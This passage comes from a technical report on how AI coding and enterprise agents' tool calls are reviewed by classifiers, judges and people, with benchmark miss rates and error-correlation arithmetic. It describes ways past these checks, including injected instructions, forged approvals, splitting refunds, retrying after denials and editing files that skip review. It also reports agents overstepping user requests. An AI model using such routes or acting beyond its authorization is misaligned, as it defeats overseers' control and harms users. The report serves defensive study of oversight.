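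Neither company shows the action reviewer the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic considers monitoring that reasoning a separate, complementary check. An action reviewer can stop a harmful command even if the agent conceals its motives, and a reasoning monitor may reveal bad intentions behind a command that looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues agree that Auto-review is no defense against a scheming model, which could write an innocent-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

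### Rules about facts outside the conversation

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, add a company's own rules to the reviewer's input. Google Cloud's overview describes the process:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. A checkpoint called Agent Gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent.
3. The gateway looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to a policy engine with the proposed call and the chat history.
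4. A language model, the judge, checks whether the call matches what the user requested and whether it obeys the rules.
5. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message.

The agent's software never receives a rejected call, so it cannot run one by accident. But the engine cannot evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* warns that a streamed response may produce no verdict or an error, so companies have to turn streaming off for the agents they want to check. Companies can choose to turn off the comparison with the user's request and keep only the rules.

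Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reports Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's one rule allows it to send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge lets it email the results to the controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. When the agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it.

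The judge can apply such a rule only if its input includes the relevant facts. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, advises companies to include facts such as the date of the earnings release in the agent's instructions. This works for a date that someone can enter in advance, but less well for facts that arise during the task.

In an example from Google Cloud's guide to writing rules, a rule forbids the agent to launch a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user asks for a launch, and the judge denies it because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a named vice president has approved a budget of $50,000, and the judge allows the launch. Google presents this as the correct outcome, although nobody has confirmed the approval with the vice president. In effect, the rule only requires someone to state that an approval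 exists. To verify the approval, the judge would need access to a record that the user cannot create or change.

An attacker might exploit the same weakness. Google Cloud's overview lists chat history among the judge's inputs but doesn't specify whether that history includes the results of earlier tool calls. If it does, an email that falsely reports an approval could have the same effect as the user's statement.

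Judging one call at a time can also miss a pattern. *Google judges an agent's intent at runtime* (2026) describes a Google scenario in which a malicious customer requests a refund for a $120 software license, part of a $149 order. The judge denies the request because a rule forbids refunds of more than $30 for opened digital goods. The customer then splits the request into eight refunds of $20, and each one passes. The refunds total $160, more than the price of the whole order. A separate anomaly detector flags the total, and an administrator writes a new rule. The judge receives the chat history and could in principle add up the refunds, but it is safer to do such sums in code, as with the limit on drug doses.

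### Does more context improve the verdict?

Anthropic tested different inputs to its classifier on overeager actions and settled on user messages and tool calls. Adding the agent's prose and tool results made the classifier perform worse. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic suspects that the classifier works better with a short record and that the agent's account of events can bias its decisions.

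This evidence is useful but not strong. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and the set of real overeager actions it describes has only 52 examples. It also doesn't separate the effect of the prose from that of the tool results, so the prose may have caused all the harm, and the tool results may have been harmless or even helpful.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that more context helped a different kind of reviewer, a model that looks for errors in proposed software changes. In the simplest version, the model received only the "diff", the lines that would change. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the whole repository and run code. The diff alone often leaves out how a change affects code elsewhere. Further training for code review improved the results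 again.

The two findings are compatible because the reviewers check different things. OpenAI's code reviewer checks whether a change works, and much of the evidence for that is in the rest of the repository. Anthropic's classifier checks what the user authorized, and most of the evidence for that is in the user's own messages. A long record of the agent's work adds little evidence of authorization and may make an unauthorized step look like a natural part of the job.

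The code reviewer can get its extra information by running tests itself, whereas the added prose in Anthropic's experiment was the agent's account of its own work. A test that the reviewer runs is better evidence than a message from the agent that the tests passed.

The costs of a mistake differ too. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to make the comments that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

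where C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost for a person to check the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage from a wrong one. They deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would trust its comments. That is a reasonable choice for code that will go through further tests, but a bad one for a command that deletes a company's only backup.

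Neither finding establishes what a reviewer should see when an attacker is present. OpenAI evaluated its code reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects, where hostile instructions are presumably rare. A repository can contain hostile instructions just as a bill can, and running its code adds other risks.

Still, the results suggest that the source of extra information matters more than the amount. A reviewer could look up the owner of job abc123 in the cluster's records, or compare the account on the bill with earlier payments to the electricity company, without reading the agent's explanation or the bill's full text. Of the four products, Codex comes closest to this approach with its read-only checks, but its reviewer also reads the agent's messages and the tool results.

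### What happens after a refusal

A refusal does not have to end the task. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and instructs it to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the decision. Codex also instructs its agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround, and to stop and ask the user if it has no materially safer alternative. Chrome's Critic sends feedback to the planner, which revises its plan.

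If every false block ended the session, even a false-block rate of 0.4% would disrupt long tasks, but an agent that can retry usually loses only one step. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. In their sample of 10,000 actions, it did so after four of the seven denials and asked the user after the other three. *The Verifier Tax* found much lower recovery in simulated customer service. This may be because a coding agent can often get the same result with a different command, whereas there is usually only one way to issue a refund.

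Retries also give a hijacked agent more chances. If a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. A reviewer that rejects one version of an action will probably reject a similar one, so the true figures should be lower, but the risk still grows with each attempt.

For this reason, the products limit repeated denials. Claude Code ends the process after three denials in a row or twenty in a session if no user is present to ask. Codex stops after three in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews, counting only within a single turn (its work in response to one user message). An approval resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, so an agent could avoid the first limit by mixing harmless requests with dangerous ones. If one review in six ended in a denial, the agent would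 also stay under the second limit for the whole turn. A limit on the session's total, like Claude Code's, would eventually stop it.

The judge's stated reason is also a risk, because it can show an attacker what to change. Google lets administrators replace the reason with a fixed message, and its documentation links this option to the risk of exposing information.

A Codex user who thinks the reviewer wrongly denied a recent action can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which now sees the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

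## How often do reviewers approve dangerous actions?

Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how often their reviewing models approve actions they should stop, and Anthropic has also compared its reviewer with people. The models' published miss rates range from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because the tests contain very different actions.

### The companies' own figures

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it published results for three sets of actions. The table shows the error rates of the fast first stage alone and of the complete classifier.

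| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false blocks, but it more than doubles the miss rate on the real actions and triples it on the leaks. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards, and actions that nobody noticed might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

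In OpenAI's April 2026 results, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, all of which users had also approved. It wrongly approved 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. The prompt injection figure rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. A miss rate therefore depends partly on which actions the test's designers count as dangerous.

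These figures can't show which product is safer, because Auto mode's 17% was measured on real actions and Auto-review's 9.7% on synthetic ones. The false-block rates also have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, and it falls to 0.07% if actions that stayed inside are included.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and tested whether auto mode caught them. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the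 miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

### When dangerous actions are rare

A classifier with auto mode's error rates, a 0.4% false-block rate and a 17% miss rate, could block more harmless actions than dangerous ones because harmless actions are far more common. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would stop about 8 of those 10 and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified.

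In general, the share of blocks that are justified is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of actions that are dangerous, m is the miss rate and f is the false-block rate. With m = 17% and f = 0.4%, the results are:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of blocks justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
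| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 36 | 96% |

If each block interrupted a person, that person would soon start overriding the classifier, because there would be five false alarms for every real one. In Claude Code, a false alarm does little harm because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. Anthropic accepts that the second stage lets through more dangerous actions because the first stage on its own would block about 850 harmless ones.

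In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review judged 720 requests and denied seven. By the same arithmetic, if it denies 0.9% of requests that users would have approved, it would deny six or seven of 720 even if none were dangerous. The seven denials are therefore no evidence that it stopped anything harmful.

Benchmarks give little idea of what share of agents' actions are dangerous in real use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless-looking tasks, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Agents in three permissive products went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. These are shares of whole runs, in scenarios chosen because an overeager agent would fail them. In one comparison, Claude Code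 never went beyond the request when it spelled out what the user consented to, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that passage.

### Recognizing the danger but assuming consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a command that would delete data or overwrite the history of a shared code base. But it accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which does not authorize overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one.

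Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block many actions that users wanted, because people rarely list every step they are authorizing.

### Why AmPermBench found far more misses

AmPermBench, a benchmark from April 2026, consists almost entirely of this kind of problem. Its 128 requests, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), are to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove old branches of code. Some requests identify one target. Others give only a ticket number or a range of tickets, and the vaguest contain only a comment that some old jobs "could use attention". The permitted targets are placed beside similar ones that the agent should leave alone, and an answer key lists which are which.

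With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the requests led to 253 state-changing actions, 142 of them out of scope. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. But many of these actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets agents edit files in the project folder without review.

| How the agent acted | Out of scope, allowed | Out of scope, blocked | In scope, allowed | In scope, blocked |
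|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

The 51 unreviewed edits are a gap in review coverage. In the simulated environments, files in the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record instead, which had the same effect. Forty-nine of the 51 edits came from the tasks about deleting stored files. Editing a text file would not delete anything from most real storage services, so the benchmark probably exaggerates this problem. But the problem is real for teams that control their servers through configuration files kept in the project.

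The 64 misjudged actions are errors by the classifier itself. Of the 160 actions it judged, it failed to block 70.3% of those out of scope and blocked 31.9% of those in scope. It blocked more actions in high-impact environments than in low-impact ones, but was not much more accurate. The overall miss rate was 74.7% in high-impact environments, down from 88.1% in low-impact ones, while the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

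Ji and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test. As they say, its rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because a test made of borderline cases will produce more errors than a sample of everyday work. Another model, Claude Opus, labeled the actions by comparing them with the answer key, and a human annotator agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked.

### Rules that nobody had stated

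A November 2026 rerun of AmPermBench casts doubt on what those misses mean. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that were not in the user's request or any earlier tool result.

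For example, in the broadest requests, the user asks the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, rather than "my stale jobs", yet under the answer key the agent may act only on the user's own jobs. A careful person could not have known that rule but might have asked.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify the environment, owner and component it covered, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

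| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing only the reviewer's strictness could not have achieved. The figures for Claude Code are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its verdicts on them varied. It missed 13 on one occasion, 10 on another and 16 on a third.

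Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more dangerous actions with them. Claude Code missed one of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorized actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Reviewers still made some errors after the researchers stated the rules. A cancellation command may not show whose job it is, as with job abc123. When several models were tested with the same procedure, reviewers that could not see tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, even with the scope stated. Reviewers that could see the results missed 4%. The reviewer's input contained no hostile text in these tests, so they measured how much hiding tool results increases missed cancellations, but not how well it protects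 reviewers from such text.

Codex's reviewer made almost the opposite mistake to the one Anthropic described. It sometimes rated an action as poorly authorized and still approved it. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always noting that the action was small or reversible.

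Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. However, these sentences were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. Users would have to write their own and would sometimes leave out the relevant rule.

### How people compare

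For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment and approve or refuse an AI agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers made nearly all the mistakes that auto mode made. They stopped only 6 commands that auto mode approved, while auto mode stopped 800 that they approved. Blocking every command that either one refused would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

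Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached fifty prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

It is hard to know how well these results transfer to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose company depends on a database would probably read a command to delete it more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands also suited auto mode, because its known weakness, accepting weak evidence of consent, matters less when a command is plainly dangerous. Willison accepts that constant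 prompts do not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample.

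In two smaller experiments, people did much better than 13.6%. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user says an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the report contains the raw invoices.

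Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Tool call, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

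In the last design, reviewers could read, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file to the auditor. More information clearly seems to help. It is less certain that the last design works better than the full log, because only 20 people used each design and the estimate is compatible with no difference.

The second experiment involved people who do not work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 people who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Of these participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved an unrequested public post about the trip. Some may have welcomed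 the extra help, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

In both experiments, sessions were short and over a third of the actions were dangerous or unwanted. Reviewers had also just read the goals or, in two of Hossain and colleagues' designs, could see the user's restriction on the screen. Most real approval prompts are for harmless actions, and after approving dozens of them, a person has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Anthropic's study resembles these conditions more closely, so its 13.6% is probably nearer to everyday performance, though the exact figure depends on the setting.

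### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through prompts without reading them, which may be right, but these figures alone don't prove it. A careful user would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all of them concerned harmless commands, and people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

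Better evidence of careless approval comes from developers' reports of their own habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

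Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were almost as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). Developers who inspected the exact changes to files, however, were more careful about some actions, including destructive commands. Code review cannot replace reviewing actions, because a command can leak a password without changing any code.

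Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavy users may still differ in other ways. The survey doesn't establish that awareness makes anyone careless, but it doesn't support the idea that warnings alone would solve the problem.

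The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior. The researchers also discarded 380 of the 583 responses, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which is based on interviews and another survey, found similar behavior. Its participants described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

One response is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, so sending a person more actions to review can make a system less safe. As a rough illustration based on the tester study, suppose a person stops 17% of dangerous actions when prompts are few and 5% when there are many. If a filter forwarded only a few actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones, the person would stop about 14% of all dangerous actions, compared with 5% without the filter.

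People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily review them more carefully. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. These participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

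Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its study suggests that this will help only if reviews are rare and users take the time to read the command. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the prompt should also state what the action will do, since their volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe actions when they saw only a short description.

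## When is a second reviewer independent?

If a reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten, a second reviewer could catch most of those, but only if the two tend to miss different actions. The same problem arises between an agent and a single reviewer, because the agent has in effect judged an action acceptable by proposing it, and a reviewer with the same weaknesses is likely to agree.

### Four kinds of separation

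A reviewer can be separate from the agent, or from another reviewer, in four ways. The table shows how each applies to the bill with two payees.

| What is separate | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call | The same model judges the payments in a new conversation | It may misread the bill just as the agent did |
| The information | The reviewer looks up earlier payments to the electricity company | It may misjudge what it finds, or the records may be wrong |
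| The training | A model from another company reads the same bill | Both models may believe a forged bill |
| The authority | The agent cannot change the reviewer, its rules or its verdict | The reviewer may still make the agent's mistake |

Reviewers in current products are usually independent in some ways but not others. Claude Code's reviewer runs in a separate call and never receives tool results, but it comes from the same company as the agent. Codex's reviewer is a second Codex agent that receives much of the same material as the first.

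The other three provide little protection without separate authority. Some reviewers read standing instructions from a project file, and an agent that can edit this file unchecked could add a false claim that the user consented. An agent that relays the reviewer's verdict to the enforcer could report an approval the reviewer never gave. Accuracy tests would not reveal either gap, because they run the reviewer with its proper rules.

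### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of dangerous actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. The share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only q² remains. If the reviewers always miss the same actions, ρ is 1 and the total is q, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

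The same formula applies to false blocks. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones, and that ρ is the same for both kinds of error.

| ρ | Dangerous actions that both miss | Harmless actions that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer misses 55% of the dangerous actions that the first one missed.

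A second reviewer that misses too much adds little, even if its misses are barely correlated with the first reviewer's. The counts in Anthropic's study of professional testers imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and auto mode's, but the testers missed so much that adding their review would hardly have helped.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

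Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. A run counted as a failure if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

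Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected from their separate failure rates.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. They also warned that other applications might give different results. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the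 Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several agent products.

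Other shared failures came from ambiguous specifications. A vague user request can mislead several reviewers in the same way, as happened with all three products that Yang and colleagues tested.

### Language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. These percentages leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ.

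More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with 60% agreement, Kim and colleagues found that agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, after accounting for accuracy. Agreement rose by more than 5 points when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore reduce shared mistakes only slightly if both models are very capable.

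Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract that effect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it is higher when they make more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with capability.

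Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

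This pattern does not prove that similarity causes lenient judgments. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Both studies also rely mainly on exam questions, which differ from decisions about whether to allow an agent's action.

### Does a new conversation help?

An agent could review its own action by answering a follow-up question in the same conversation. This takes little extra compute, because the model can reuse most of what it has already computed. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that it also makes the model more lenient. They asked ten models to rate code changes and computer actions, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one where the user presented them.

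In one test, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an injected instruction when they judged it in the original conversation as in a new one. In another, models rated a correct code change above an incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the rating was a follow-up question, and 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it itself.

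Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was usually strongest for actions the model had just produced, so a test on stored examples can overstate how well self-review works. The experiments used short tasks, so the effect might be larger or smaller in long agent sessions. Still, starting a new conversation is easy and avoids most of the problem.

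Reviewing in a new conversation does not always help a model find more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five errors planted in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference may have been small because Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so even in the original conversation it was not judging mistakes it had just made.

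### Does a different model help?

Song also compared pairs of reviews in new conversations. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed many of the same errors, and the counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The automatic scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because it matched keywords against Korean text and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

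*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer received the problem and a draft, could not run the code, and returned a final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Review by Claude | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
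| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts, and Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts more. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. In this test, the stronger model working alone did better than any combination that included the weaker one. An action reviewer usually approves or blocks actions instead of rewriting them, so it would not break a working program this way. A weak reviewer could still block many harmless actions.

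A much larger dataset shows how often AI products review their own code and each other's, but not which pairing is more accurate. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports 248,641 proposed code changes that AI products both wrote and reviewed. The changes come from CodAGE, a public dataset of coding agents' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Some changes received both kinds of review.

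Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measure the number and type of comments and the time until the first review, not whether the comments were correct. In one comparison, three of the four products left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on changes from their own product. This is weak evidence against favoritism, because the changes differed in size and language, and a few heavily reviewed ones accounted for most of the gap. The study also compares products, not models, and two products can run on the same model.

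### Same family or another?

A reviewer from the agent's own model family has practical advantages. If that family includes the best model available, a reviewer from another family may be weaker. Staying with one provider also avoids sending private data to a second company. And the same model may do better as a reviewer than as an agent, because judging one action is a narrower job than finishing the task.

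The main argument for choosing a second reviewer from a different model family is that it lowers ρ, the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping data, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, both would miss 5.8% of those actions at the same-family correlation and 4.1% at the different-family correlation.

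This benefit disappears if the outside reviewer is much weaker. With miss rates q₁ and q₂, the share that both miss is

q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)].

If the first reviewer misses 10%, the outside one misses 20%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.34, both miss 6.1%. That is slightly worse than adding a same-family reviewer that misses 10%. The correlations come from product labels, so the example only illustrates the tradeoff.

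A more capable reviewer is not always better either. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that larger verifiers sometimes don't help, for instance when checking answers from strong models. As agents improve, their remaining errors may be the hardest to recognize from the answer alone.

Giving a reviewer different information can help even if the model stays the same. Two reviewer models from different companies will probably both accept a forged electricity bill if they read nothing else, but a single reviewer that can see past payments could notice the unfamiliar account. If one of two reviewers never sees untrusted text, the same injected line can't mislead both. Ordinary code differs from the agent even more than another model does, and in VerAct it avoided the mistakes with times and sums that models made when they checked their own actions.

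A sensible default is therefore a capable reviewer, from the agent's model family or another, in a new conversation and with evidence and rules that the agent cannot change. A second model family is most worth using for the few actions that would do serious harm, provided it is nearly as good as the first. It also gives some protection if a flaw in one company's training affects all of its models.

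### What a panel adds

Adding more reviewers soon stops helping if their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

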